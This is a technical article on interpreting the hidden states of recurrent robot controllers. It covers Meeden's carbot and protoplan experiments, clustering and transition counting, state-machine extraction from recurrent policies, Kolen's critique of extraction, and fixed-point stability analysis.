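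The plot omits component 1, which by construction has the largest variance, and Meeden and colleagues do not explain why. That component may have tracked something common to both goals, such as the switch between forward and backward motion, but readers cannot check. The team also does not report how much variance any component explains, so components 2 and 3 could account for half the variation or a twentieth of it. The paper shows only one of the 190 possible pairs of the 20 components, from one of 20 networks, and gives no rule for drawing the boundaries of the four regions. The team also did not change the hidden state during a run to see whether the car would act differently.

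A more serious doubt about the four regions is that the network's inputs alone could produce them. If the goal unit is +1 for seeking and −1 for avoiding, as in Meeden's later experiments, the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $i$ differs between the two goals by $2u_i$, where $u_i$ is the weight from the goal unit. This difference is present at every step, so the hidden states will almost inevitably form two separate groups unless the goal weights are tiny. The last motor settings were also inputs, and alternating turns change them at every step. That change alone could make the hidden state alternate between two regions. Auto-association probably strengthened both effects, because it trained the hidden layer to keep enough information about its inputs to reproduce them.

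The paper's text and summary diagram disagree about which turns the car made. According to the text, it alternated forward-left and backward-right turns for both goals. In the diagram, it made those turns only when seeking the light, and made backward-left and forward-right turns when avoiding it. If the diagram is correct, the four regions might simply correspond to four motor commands, and the plot would add little to a list of what the car did. If the text is correct, the same two commands correspond to different regions depending on the goal, which the goal input could explain.

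A simple control would have been to run the same analysis on the 11 input values alone. If the same four regions had appeared, the plot would not be evidence that the network remembers or computes anything. Without that control, the 1993 figure shows that the hidden states correspond to the phases of the behaviour, but not that they contain anything beyond the current goal and the last command.

### Nine clusters of hidden states

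In *Towards Planning*, Meeden (1994) asked whether the hidden state retains a record of how the car reached its goal. Her controller had five hidden units. It did not receive motor settings as inputs or get the extra training in prediction and copying. Any record of earlier actions therefore had to come through the context units or the current sensor readings.

She also replaced the touch sensors with four sonar sensors, which existed only in the simulator. A wall at distance $d$ gave a reading of $1 - d/8$ if it was within 8 units, and 0 otherwise, so the car could detect a wall before hitting it.

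Meeden trained one network for 200,000 steps, by which time it was being punished 16.9% of the time. She then ran it for 1,000 more steps and saved the five hidden activations each time the car achieved a goal, which gave her 67 hidden states. She grouped these by their distance across all five activations instead of projecting them. The procedure joins each state to its nearest neighbour, which may be another state or an existing group represented by its average, and continues until all the states are in one tree.

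She divided the tree into nine clusters and described the driving that had led to each:

| Cluster | Goal achieved | Driving that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid | Two-point turn: backward-left, forward-right, backward-left |
| 2 | Avoid | Backward-left semicircle |
| 3 | Seek | Many turns, ending with backward-left and forward-right |
| 4 | Avoid | One-point turn: backward-left, then forward-right |
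| 5 | Avoid | One-point turn near the west wall |
| 6 | Seek | Zigzag |
| 7 | Seek | Many turns: backward-right and forward-left |
| 8 | Both | Repeated contact with walls |
| 9 | Seek | Forward-left semicircle, with backward-right turns near walls |

Clusters 1 to 5 form one half of the tree, and clusters 6 to 9 form the other. The first half holds 33 states, and all but five of them come from avoiding the light.

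Those five make up cluster 3. In each case the car was seeking the light, but finished with a backward-left turn followed by a forward-right one. This network rarely used either turn while seeking, and apart from these five cases it used the two in succession only while avoiding. The hidden states at the end resembled those of successful avoidance, although the car had just reached the light. Cluster 8 contains the reverse case, in which the car got stuck in the corner by the light while trying to avoid it, and used forward-left and backward-right turns to get out. The network normally used those turns while seeking, and the hidden states were in the seeking half.

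Meeden argued from these exceptions that the hidden state cannot depend on the final sensor readings alone. A car that has reached the light is in the lower left corner facing the light, while a car that has avoided it faces away and may be almost anywhere. If the final readings determined the grouping, the two kinds of state would not mix. The mixing is more striking because the final goal input also differed. She concluded that the hidden states reflect some of the history that led up to the goal.

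The exceptions rule out the final readings as the whole explanation, but they are weaker evidence that the hidden states store history. The hidden layer feeds the motor outputs directly, so two hidden states that produce the same command may be similar for that reason alone, whatever came before. Cluster 3 may lie where it does because its states have the same last command as the avoiding states.

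Clusters 4 and 5 are more informative. Cluster 4 includes the sequence of three backward-left commands followed by one forward-right command, while cluster 5 includes two backward-left commands followed by three forward-right commands. Both sequences end with the same command, so the last command cannot explain why they fall in different clusters. But the runs in cluster 5 also took place near the west wall, where the sonar readings would differ. A clean test would compare cases with the same final readings and command but different routes, and the 67 states probably include few such cases.

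The clusters also come from a single network, and Meeden found that networks differ in how their states cluster. She shows one tree in which the states are well spread out and another in which all the states from successful seeking are tightly clumped. She expected tightly clumped states to be of no use for guiding behaviour.

### Transferring the states to new networks

Meeden used the term "protoplan" for the hidden state at the moment the robot reached a goal, because she thought it might be a first step towards planning. To find out whether protoplans contain usable information, she gave them to new networks that were learning the same task.

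She trained five networks with sensors and goals for 300,000 steps each and took the best, which received punishment on only 11% of test steps. She ran it for another 1,000 steps and saved 134 protoplans, along with 654 inputs from up to five steps before each goal. A separate feedforward network then learned to output the right protoplan for each input. Because the same input often preceded several different protoplans, the network could not do this perfectly and learned to output blends of them.

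Finally, she trained five new controllers that had no goal unit but received the sensor readings and, at every step, the protoplan returned by this memory network. The memory network still needed the current goal, which came from the simulator's record. Five other controllers received only sensor readings.

| Inputs to the controller | Punishment over 300,000 training steps | Punishment in 1,000 test steps | Training steps until punishment stayed below 35% |
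|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 58.1% | 57.0% | – |
| Sensors and goal | 29.3% | 12.9% | 114,600 |
| Sensors and protoplan | 26.3% | 13.9% | 80,800 |

Protoplans were clearly better than sensors alone. But in the final test they were no better than a plain goal signal, as the difference between 12.9% and 13.9% was not significant. Any evidence that protoplans contain more than the goal has to come from the speed of learning.

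That evidence is thin. The difference between 80,800 and 114,600 steps was not significant either, because one of the five protoplan networks learned slowly. When Meeden removed it, the average fell to 69,000 steps and the difference became significant. Her averages imply that the slow network took about 128,000 steps, more than the average for networks with a goal unit. Removing one network out of five after seeing the results makes a significance test hard to interpret. Meeden's 1996 summary mentions the faster learning but not the outlier.

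The strategies that the new networks adopted are a second kind of evidence. The network that supplied the protoplans drove the car in forward-left semicircles to seek the light and backward-left semicircles to avoid it. None of the other four networks trained with goals used semicircles. Two of the five protoplan networks developed both of the original network's strategies, and a third developed only the seeking one. This is suggestive, but with so few networks it could be due to chance.

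Even if the advantage is real, it is not evidence that the new controllers used a stored history of their own runs. The memory network was feedforward, so the protoplan at step $t$ was a fixed function of the current readings and goal:

$$q_t = R(x_t, g_t)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the sensor readings, $g_t$ for the goal, $R$ for the trained memory network and $q_t$ for the five protoplan values. The new car's earlier actions could affect $q_t$ only by changing where the car now was and which goal it had. The protoplans could pass on the first network's way of sorting situations, which may well help a network that is just starting to learn. They keep little of the history that Meeden looked for in the nine clusters, because the memory network blends protoplans that followed the same input.

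### Disturbing the protoplans

Meeden next examined one of the two networks that had copied both strategies. The activity of its protoplan units differed fairly clearly between seeking and avoidance. Unit 2 rose almost to its maximum and stayed there whenever the car was seeking the light, much as a goal unit would. Unit 3 was also active during seeking but sometimes fluctuated between about 0.4 and 0.6. Units 1 and 4 were highly active only during avoidance, and unit 5 was never active.

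The fluctuations in unit 3 coincided with zigzagging, in which the car alternated forward-left and forward-right turns. The car zigzagged when it started its approach from the far right of the box, because a plain forward-left semicircle from there would run it into the south wall. It turned forward-right when unit 3 fell and forward-left when unit 3 rose.

To test whether unit 3 caused the turns, Meeden replayed one such approach and held the unit constant from step 47 to step 51, without changing the surroundings.

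| Step | Original run | Unit 3 held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | Forward-right | Forward-left |
| 48 | Forward-left | Backward-right |
| 49 | Forward-right | Forward-left |
| 50 | Forward-left | Backward-right |
| 51 | Forward-right | Backward-right |

All the forward-right turns disappeared. Step 47 gives the clearest comparison, because the two runs were identical until then. From step 48 on, the car's position and sensor readings were different, and it made the first backward-right turn because the changed action had brought it close to the wall. Meeden repeated the test on later fluctuations of unit 3, and the zigzag disappeared each time.

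Avoidance was harder to disrupt. The car normally backed away from the light in a left-hand semicircle and switched to forward-right near a wall, and units 1 and 4 dipped at each switch. Meeden raised both units to 0.7, but the car still made forward-right turns. Lowering both to 0.5 did not remove the backward-left turns either. The behaviour changed only when she lowered both to 0.1, which replaced every backward-left turn with a forward-right one.

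In her view, the network hardly needs the protoplan to turn away from a wall, which is a reaction to a single sonar reading, but the zigzag depends on comparing two light readings and has less direct support from the sensors. The change may have been so severe for another reason. Units 1 and 4 were high only during avoidance, and this controller had no goal unit. Setting both to 0.1 may have removed its main signal to avoid the light, in which case the test disrupted the goal rather than the timing of a turn.

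The other four protoplan networks showed the same general pattern. Those with strategies most like the original network's were the most sensitive to disturbance, while those that had developed their own strategies responded to it only in certain situations.

These tests go further than the 1993 plot because Meeden changed an activation and observed a different action. However, she changed the second network's input units, which held values derived from the first network's hidden layer. She did not alter that hidden layer while the first network was driving. Her results show that the second controller used an input it had learned to use. Whether the first car's turns depended on the states in the nine clusters remains untested, as does any causal role for regions A to D.

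Later work used the word protoplan in a different sense. *Bringing up robot* (Blank, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) uses it for sequences of behaviour that a robot abstracts from its own experience and that could lead it to protogoals, the places it finds interesting. These sequences form one level of a proposed architecture in which a robot develops without a set task. *Curiosity*, a poster by Meeden, Blank and Marshall, includes a protoplan layer in a recurrent network that learns by predicting at two levels.

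### One task, several strategies

Meeden's 1996 experiments give some idea of how far the 1993 regions apply to other controllers for the same car. She trained five-unit networks on the light task, ten by the back-propagation method described above and ten by a genetic algorithm, and classified their driving. The genetic algorithm kept a population of 50 networks, scored each on six runs of 20 steps, and replaced the loser of each paired comparison with a randomly altered copy of the winner.

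Nine of the back-propagation networks met her standard of punishment on no more than 35% of 5,000 consecutive steps. Eight networks from the genetic algorithm met it or came close.

| Strategy | Back-propagation (9 networks) | Genetic algorithm (8 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Semicircles, forward to seek and backward to avoid | 5 | 1 |
| One-point turn, with different turns for each goal | 4 | 0 |
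| Two-point turn, the same for both goals | 0 | 4 |
| Many-point turn, the same for both goals | 0 | 3 |

Every back-propagation network had a separate set of actions for each goal, while all but one of the genetic-algorithm networks used a single set for both. The genetic-algorithm networks received more punishment, 33.29% against 24.18%, because a car that always makes the same turns must sometimes move the wrong way relative to the light. But they reached their goals about as quickly from a range of starting positions, averaging 13.61 steps against 13.35, so the step counts alone would give an observer no reason to suspect that the controllers worked differently.

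The details of training matter too. In her thesis, Meeden had used a genetic algorithm with a larger population and a different scoring rule, and its networks drove full circles for both goals. She also compared the weights from the goal unit with the other weights in each network. On average, the goal weights were 0.99 times the size of the others in back-propagation networks and 0.70 times in genetic-algorithm networks, which she took as some evidence that the genetic-algorithm networks relied less on the goal. But this is a poor measure, because the ratio was 0.80 in genetic-algorithm networks whose goal input was always zero and which therefore could not have used it.

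The 1993 paper's statement that all 20 networks adopted the same basic strategies is consistent with these results because it describes behaviour more coarsely, as turning towards the light and then approaching it. Several of the 1996 strategies would fit that description. The 20 networks also all learned by back-propagation. Regions A to D come from one of them, which had different actions, or at least different hidden states, for its two goals. A controller that makes the same two-point turn whether seeking or avoiding light might not divide its hidden states this way, but Meeden did not publish a projection of one.

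## From visited regions to action sequences

Without a rule for where each of carbot's four shaded regions ended, someone else with the same recording might have drawn three or six. Others can check an interpretation only if the researcher gives explicit rules for grouping the hidden states and then compares the groups fairly with what the robot did.

### Labels and visit maps

The researcher first saves each hidden state $h_t$ along with the run and step number, the sensor readings, the motor command and the goal. Colouring the same PCA projection by command, then by goal, then by time often shows which of these the layout of the points corresponds to.

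To make a visit map, the researcher lays a grid over the plane of two principal components and counts the recorded steps at which the hidden state falls in each cell. A high count can mean that the state keeps returning to the cell, or that it entered once and stayed while the robot was stuck against a wall, so it helps to count entries as well as steps. A cell with a high count may also contain two unrelated groups of states that differ only along the other components.

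### Clustering in the full space

Clustering algorithms can avoid that overlap because they can measure distances in the full state space. K-means starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each state to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers the total

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \mu_{c_t} \rVert^2$$

where $c_t$ is the cluster of step $t$ and $\mu_{c_t}$ is the centre of that cluster. The result can depend on the starting centres, so researchers usually run the algorithm several times and keep the lowest total. Hierarchical grouping, which gave Meeden her nine carbot clusters, instead builds a tree, and the researcher decides where to cut it.

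Neither method uses the order of the steps. A hidden Markov model does. It assumes that the controller is in one of $K$ modes at each step, that each mode produces hidden states from its own distribution (often a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$), and that the next mode depends only on the current one:

$$p(h_{1:T}, c_{1:T}) = p(c_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P_{c_{t-1} c_t} \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(h_t;\, \mu_{c_t}, \Sigma_{c_t})$$

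The word "hidden" in the name refers to the modes, which the model infers, not to hidden units. Fitting the model gives both the clusters and the table $P$ of transition probabilities. When a state lies halfway between two clusters, the states just before and after it help determine its mode.

K-means on all $n$ component scores gives the same clusters as k-means on the raw activations, because PCA only rotates the axes. K-means on only the two plotted components can give quite different clusters. In the earlier three-unit example, where only unit 3 affected the motor command, no clustering of the first two scores could separate left turns from right turns.

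Using the full space makes that separation possible but does not guarantee it. With $K = 2$, k-means would probably split the same cloud along component 1, which has 38 times the variance of unit 3. Scaling the units or allowing more clusters may help. For a network with hundreds of units, keeping enough components to explain 95% or 99% of the variance is a reasonable way to reduce noise, provided the researcher computes $V v_k$ for the discarded components and finds that they have little effect on the motors.

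### How many clusters

K-means returns $K$ clusters even if the data contain none. The total it minimizes tends to fall as $K$ rises and reaches zero when every distinct state has its own cluster, so we can't choose $K$ by minimizing it.

One common measure is the silhouette. If $a$ is a state's average distance to the other states in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

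$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 indicate states on a border between clusters. As a second check, the researcher tests stability by clustering one half of the runs, using those centres to label the other half, and comparing the labels with a fresh clustering of that other half. If the two sets of labels disagree badly, the boundaries are probably arbitrary. For a hidden Markov model, the researcher can also choose the $K$ that gives held-out runs the highest probability.

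Other algorithms infer the number of clusters from the density of the points. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, applied one of these, HDBSCAN, to features recorded from robot tasks. To make their state machines easier to inspect, they then reran k-means with the number of clusters HDBSCAN had found, which removed artefacts due to noise. The researcher still has to choose a minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN.

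### Counting transitions

Once every step has a cluster label, the researcher counts how often cluster $j$ follows cluster $i$ and divides by the number of steps that leave from $i$:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}$$

Suppose a run of 100 steps starts in cluster 1, ends in cluster 2 and spends 50 steps in each. It contains 99 transitions:

| From | To cluster 1 | To cluster 2 | Probability of staying |
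|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Cluster 2 | 9 | 40 | 0.82 |

The run visits each cluster ten times, for five steps on average. If the next cluster depended only on the current one, visit lengths would vary widely. About a fifth of the visits to cluster 1 would last a single step, and about a third would last more than five. If every visit in the recording lasts exactly five steps, a two-state description leaves out whatever sets that length, either in the network or in the regular layout of the robot's surroundings.

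The researcher can draw the result as a state machine, with a circle for each cluster and an arrow for each frequent transition. The researcher labels each circle with the cluster's most common motor command and each arrow with the sensor readings that usually accompany the switch. The arrows matter most for finding a behavioural strategy because they show the conditions for switching. If the data come from several runs, the researcher must leave out the false transition from the end of one run to the start of the next.

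### What a match with actions proves

Suppose the two clusters above go with motor commands as follows:

| | Forward-left | Backward-right |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 45 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 10 | 40 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing the cluster $C$ reduces uncertainty about the action $A$:

$$I(C;A) = \sum_{c,a} p(c,a) \log_2 \frac{p(c,a)}{p(c)\,p(a)}$$

Forward-left makes up 55% of the steps, so the uncertainty about the action is 0.99 bits without knowing the cluster. The actions split 90 to 10 within cluster 1, which leaves 0.47 bits, and 80 to 20 within cluster 2, which leaves 0.72. The average is 0.60, so knowing the cluster removes 0.40 of the 0.99 bits.

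This is weak evidence that the clusters mean something. The network computes its action from the hidden state, so almost any sensible division of the state space will share information with the current action. A network with no memory could produce the same table. A researcher could get the full 0.99 bits without learning anything, simply by dividing the state space according to the motor command.

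A better test is whether the cluster helps predict what the robot will do later, beyond what the current sensor readings already tell. In symbols, the quantity of interest is

$$I(C_t; A_{t+k} \mid X_t, A_t)$$

the information that the cluster at step $t$ provides about the action $k$ steps later, given the current readings $X_t$ and the current action $A_t$. The readings should include the goal if the network receives it. The current action belongs there too, because a car that alternates two turns has a predictable next turn.

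The researcher trains one predictor on the readings and current action and another on the same inputs plus the cluster, then compares them on whole runs left out of training. Holding out random steps instead would make the test too easy, because each held-out step would have nearly identical neighbours in the training data.

The comparison also needs a baseline from shuffled labels, because small samples produce mutual information by chance. With two clusters and two actions over 100 steps, random labels average about 0.007 bits. With 20 clusters of five steps each and four equally common actions, they average about 0.5 bits, more than the 0.40 in the example. Shuffling step by step destroys the slow changes in the real labels, so the baseline is too low. Sliding the whole sequence of labels by a random number of steps, or swapping sequences between runs, preserves those changes.

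### Groupings in an arm and a hand

Clusters may not appear even when the robot's behaviour has obvious phases. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated arm that approaches a block, grasps it and retracts. They recorded 256 activations from two feedforward layers, compressed them to 50 numbers with a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a short, noisy code), and plotted the result with t-SNE.

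Pitsillos and colleagues found "not a clear grouping" of the three behaviours. The points for approach merged into those for grasp, which merged into those for retract. They interpret this arrangement as reflecting the order in which the behaviours occur. A simpler explanation could be that the arm's position changes smoothly from one behaviour to the next, and the layers have no memory, so their activations depend only on the current observation. Points in a plot of the raw observations might merge in the same places.

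The compressed states were useful even though they did not form clusters. With them as the only input to the part of the controller that chooses between behaviours, training reached about 80% success in around 700 episodes, compared with about 2,000 for the original design. Running k-means on this recording with $K = 3$ would have divided the states into three groups despite the lack of clusters, possibly with a boundary in the middle of a transition.

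A year earlier, the AI company OpenAI had grouped the memory of a robot hand in a different way. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a recording of one simulated run, 1,500 steps or two minutes long, from a controller with 1,024 LSTM units. The team arranged the cell states in a matrix $X$ with one row per unit and one column per step, and applied non-negative matrix factorization:

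$$X \approx W H, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0$$

With six factors, $W$ is a 1,024 × 6 matrix giving each unit's share in each factor, and $H$ is a 6 × 1,500 matrix giving each factor's strength over time. Here $W$ and $H$ do not denote the network's own weights and states. Because neither matrix has negative entries, factors cannot cancel each other, which tends to make a factor easier to interpret than a principal component.

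This method groups units that are active together, whereas k-means, as used above, groups time steps. After colouring the units by factor, the team saw four distinct groups and matched when each was active to the hand's movements. One group, for example, was active when the hand flipped the cube back towards the palm, and stayed active for a long time when the hand struggled to rotate a face.

In its post about the project, OpenAI went further and said that the dominant group shows whether the hand is about to spin the cube or rotate its top face. This is the right kind of claim because it concerns later actions. But the network received its goal as an input, and the goal largely determines which of the two movements comes next. As with carbot's goal unit, the groups could reflect the instruction rather than anything the network worked out. Ruling this out would require checking whether the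 groups predict the movement better than the goal and the cube's position do.

### Extracting a state machine

The methods so far describe a recording without changing the network. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, changed the network so that it could occupy only a finite number of states. They aimed to produce a Moore machine, which has a finite list of states, one action for each state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and observation.

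They first trained a recurrent network as usual and saved its hidden states and the features it computed from its observations. Then they trained two autoencoders, one for each set, whose middle layers could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. An ordinary tanh unit is steep around zero and seldom settles there, so they used

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

which is flat at zero, and rounded the result. Rounding blocks the gradients that training needs, so the backward pass treats it as if it changed nothing. This trick is called a straight-through estimator.

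Next, they inserted the autoencoders into the network, so that every hidden state passed through the three-valued code before the next step. Where performance fell, they trained the modified network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they ran the modified network, listed the distinct codes as states, filled in the transition table, and merged equivalent states with a standard minimization algorithm.

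On an artificial task with three versions, for which they knew the smallest correct machine, they recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. The exception had 50 states where 10 would do, and scored 98%. They then turned to Atari video games, where nobody knew the answer. The ranges below cover four sizes of autoencoder:

| Game | Original score | Score after extraction | States before merging | States after merging |
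|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In the Pong machine, a given observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state, so the machine needed no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so it played a fixed sequence of moves without using the screen. The losses in the last two games came from rare situations that the autoencoders reproduced poorly. In Breakout, for instance, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the modified network did not press it. A robot's rare states, such as recovery from a near fall, could disappear in the same way.

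Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to interpret because a single state often combined situations that looked quite different to a person. They kept the unmerged machine and collapsed stretches where only one path was possible. This left the decision points, which are the states where different observations lead to different futures. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal that did not substantially lower the score.

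In all seven Atari games tested, every branch could be removed without lowering the score. One branch in Pong depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which didn't affect winning. The second analysis therefore produced a Pong player that needs no observations, although the first had found one that needs no memory. Both results can be true because the games were deterministic and many strategies win. The pruned machine shows a strategy that is enough to win, but the original network may not use it.

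Danesh and colleagues also studied three simulated control tasks with some randomness, which are closer to robotics. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the pruned machine shows a full behavioural strategy. It mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and a state that pushes right, leaving the first once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, pruning still left 184 or 230 decision points, depending on the size of the autoencoder, and the team could not give a concise description.

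### Kolen's objection

Researchers were clustering the hidden states of recurrent networks to obtain state machines more than two decades before these extractions. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that such machines could be illusions.

Kolen's first argument starts from the definition of a state in the theory of computation. Two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Clustering instead groups states that are close together at one moment. Kolen ran a small network with three recurrent units from 1,000 starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01. The network output A or B, depending on the sign of the first unit. By the seventh step, some points produced A and others produced B. By the fiftieth, the points had spread across the whole region that the network visits.

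Any clustering would put the 1,000 starting points together, even though they have different futures. The extracted machine's transitions therefore appear random, although the network is deterministic. Using smaller clusters only delays this apparent randomness.

The second argument is that the apparent complexity of a computation depends on how the observer divides the space into regions. For example, an observer might check a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing r if it is right of a line and l if it is left. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, with lengths that differ by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, these records form a language in which the second run must match the first. No finite state machine can check this for runs of unlimited length, but a machine with a stack (a memory that returns the last item stored first) can. If the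 observer divides the same wheel into three regions, three runs must match, and one stack is no longer enough.

The change from one class of language to another depends on pooling wheels of every speed, and a single robot with a limited range of movements would not need unlimited counting. Even so, if a robot controller's hidden state moves steadily around a loop, an observer can divide the loop into two states or twenty, and either division will look like a state machine.

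### Replies to Kolen

Kolen accepted one use of extraction. An engineer who wants a state machine, and will discard the network after getting one, need not care whether the network worked like the machine. He objected to presenting the machine as an explanation of the network.

One response is to make the network discrete. Das and Mozer designed a network, DOLCE, that clusters its own states as it learns. They assumed that the task requires a finite set of states and that noise has blurred them. Koul and colleagues made their networks discrete after training. In both cases, a finite-state machine can describe the discrete network accurately. But a network modified after training may not work like the original, even if it scores the same. Some of carbot's networks, for example, were equally fast but drove differently.

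There is also evidence that some networks learn to behave like finite machines. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, agree that a network can reliably hold the states of a finite machine as regions of its state space, but add that networks can also learn languages that no finite machine can process. Whether a given controller resembles a finite machine therefore has to be measured.

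Kolen's definition suggests a way to test whether a cluster behaves like a single state. One can start the controller from pairs of hidden states in the same cluster, give both the same recorded inputs, and count how often their motor commands agree over the next 10 or 50 steps. The cluster passes for those inputs if the commands nearly always agree, but even a compact-looking cluster fails if they soon diverge.

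The researcher can also vary the method and check which findings hold. For the pole-balancing task, Danesh and colleagues got seven states with a small autoencoder and eight with a larger one. For Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself up, they got 12 and 42. After pruning, all four machines had four states and two decision points. The raw counts depended on the observer's choice of autoencoder size, as Kolen would expect, but the pruned structure was much more stable.

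### Extraction in 2026

Recent work puts more effort into checking the extracted machine. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) extract small machines from recurrent controllers for simulated planning tasks where the agent sees only part of its situation. They criticize the three-valued code of Koul and colleagues because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of code units. Their network selects directly from a fixed number of memory states, and the selection can be random.

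Each task has a complete mathematical model, so the extracted machine's performance can be computed exactly. On a maze task, the recurrent network scored 8.86 and a machine with three memory states scored 8.54. On a drone task, the success rates were 0.61 and 0.58. The machine's action also depends on the current observation, and the drone task has 889 possible observations, so a machine with three memory states is less simple than it sounds.

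On a harder set of tasks, the machine fell further behind the network as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues then trained the same extraction network without restricting it to a few discrete states, and it matched the original. So the loss came from the limit on memory, and a small machine would have been a poor description of that controller. This check is worth copying because without it a researcher can't tell a bad extraction from a controller that no small machine describes well.

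Pan and colleagues' extraction method is the closest to robotics. After clustering the features, they train a second recurrent network on the sequence of actions and cluster labels, then group its hidden states into the nodes of a state machine. They estimate the transition probabilities from counts and test the machine by looking for a path through it whose actions stay close to those in each test trajectory. If no path fits, they add states and try again. In a Lego-stacking task, the machine branched at the grasp, where the next step depended on the brick's starting position, and looped on an alignment step when an insertion failed.

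On a peg-insertion task, a controller built around the machine succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the controller that supplied the features. However, a separate network corrects every action the machine proposes, which weakens the support this result gives the machine. Training also pushes the second recurrent network's hidden states apart whenever the cluster label changes, so the neat phases are partly a product of the method, and they belong to a network that the researchers added. A language model named the phases, using names such as "Hold", from representative examples, so the names are not independent evidence either.

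Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by training a state machine directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 method in which a student controller learns from a teacher. The student consists of a set of modes, each with its own rule for acting. People can read and edit the student, although its modes need not match anything inside the teacher.

Another approach is to test the reading on a task with a known answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) hides a known state machine inside a control task, rewards the agent only rarely, and examines whether the agent learns to represent the machine's current state. The design deliberately separates earning reward from tracking the state, so that a good score isn't taken as evidence that the agent represents the state. A researcher could test the clustering methods described here in the same way, by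 training a controller on a task with, say, four hidden phases, running the whole procedure without looking at the answer, and counting how many phases it recovers.

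## Fixed points and cycles behind the plotted paths

When a plot of a controller's hidden states shows a dense patch that the path keeps entering, the network may be settling there or just passing through slowly. The two cases could look alike on the plot, but the network would respond differently in each to a small push or a change in the sensor readings.

The recording alone isn't enough to settle this, because it shows the next state only for the combinations of state and reading that occurred. A researcher who has the network's weights can use the update rule to compute the next state for any combination.

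### Fixed points and stability

Hold the sensor readings at a constant value $x$. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update rule maps to itself:

$$h^* = f(W h^* + U x + b)$$

A different $x$ generally gives different fixed points. To find out whether one is stable, move the state a small distance $\delta$ away from it. One step later the displacement is approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each unit's next value depends on each unit's present value. For tanh units its entries are

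$$J_{ij} = (1 - h_i^{*2})\, W_{ij}$$

Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of $J$ by the corresponding eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, all small displacements shrink toward zero and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, displacements along its eigenvector grow. A saddle has eigenvalues of both kinds, so nearby states approach it along some directions and leave along others. Complex eigenvalues make the state spiral in or out. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the Jacobian alone doesn't determine whether the fixed point is stable.

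The eigenvalues also show how long the network retains a disturbance. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, use the formula

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

for the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps and one of 0.99 gives about 100. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 could therefore hold information for as long as a short task needs, even though the network eventually forgets it.

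Some networks never settle at a point. A single unit with the rule $h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1})$ has a fixed point at 0, but the derivative there is −2, so a small displacement changes sign and doubles at each step. The unit ends up alternating between about +0.96 and −0.96, which is the simplest kind of stable cycle. Larger networks can have limit cycles that take many steps to complete, and the state returns to the cycle after a small disturbance.

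The path towards a stable fixed point or cycle is a transient, and the set of starting states that lead there is its basin of attraction. A working robot's readings change before the network can settle, so Pasemann suggests that its memory of a situation corresponds to a basin rather than to the fixed point inside it.

### A one-unit memory

The earlier two-unit example included a unit that remembered touching a wall. A simplified version shows how such a memory works:

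$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

With $x = 0$ this unit has three fixed points. The Jacobian is a single number, the derivative $2(1 - h^{*2})$. The fixed points near +0.96 and −0.96 are stable because the derivative there is about 0.17, and the fixed point at 0 is unstable because the derivative there is 2. A positive state moves toward +0.96 and a negative one toward −0.96, so 0 is the border between the two basins.

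When $x$ is held at larger positive values, the negative stable point and the unstable point are closer together, and they meet when the derivative equals 1. Setting $2(1 - h^2) = 1$ gives $h = -0.707$, and putting this into the update rule gives $x = 0.533$. For any larger $x$, both points disappear and only the positive stable point remains. Such a change in the number or type of stable states is called a bifurcation.

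Suppose the unit starts at −0.96, receives a pulse, and then has $x = 0$ again. It switches if $h$ has risen above 0 by the end of the pulse:

| Height of pulse | Shortest pulse that switches the unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None; $h$ rises to −0.80 at most and then falls back |
| 0.6 | 12 steps |
| 1.0 | 3 steps |
| 2.0 | 1 step |

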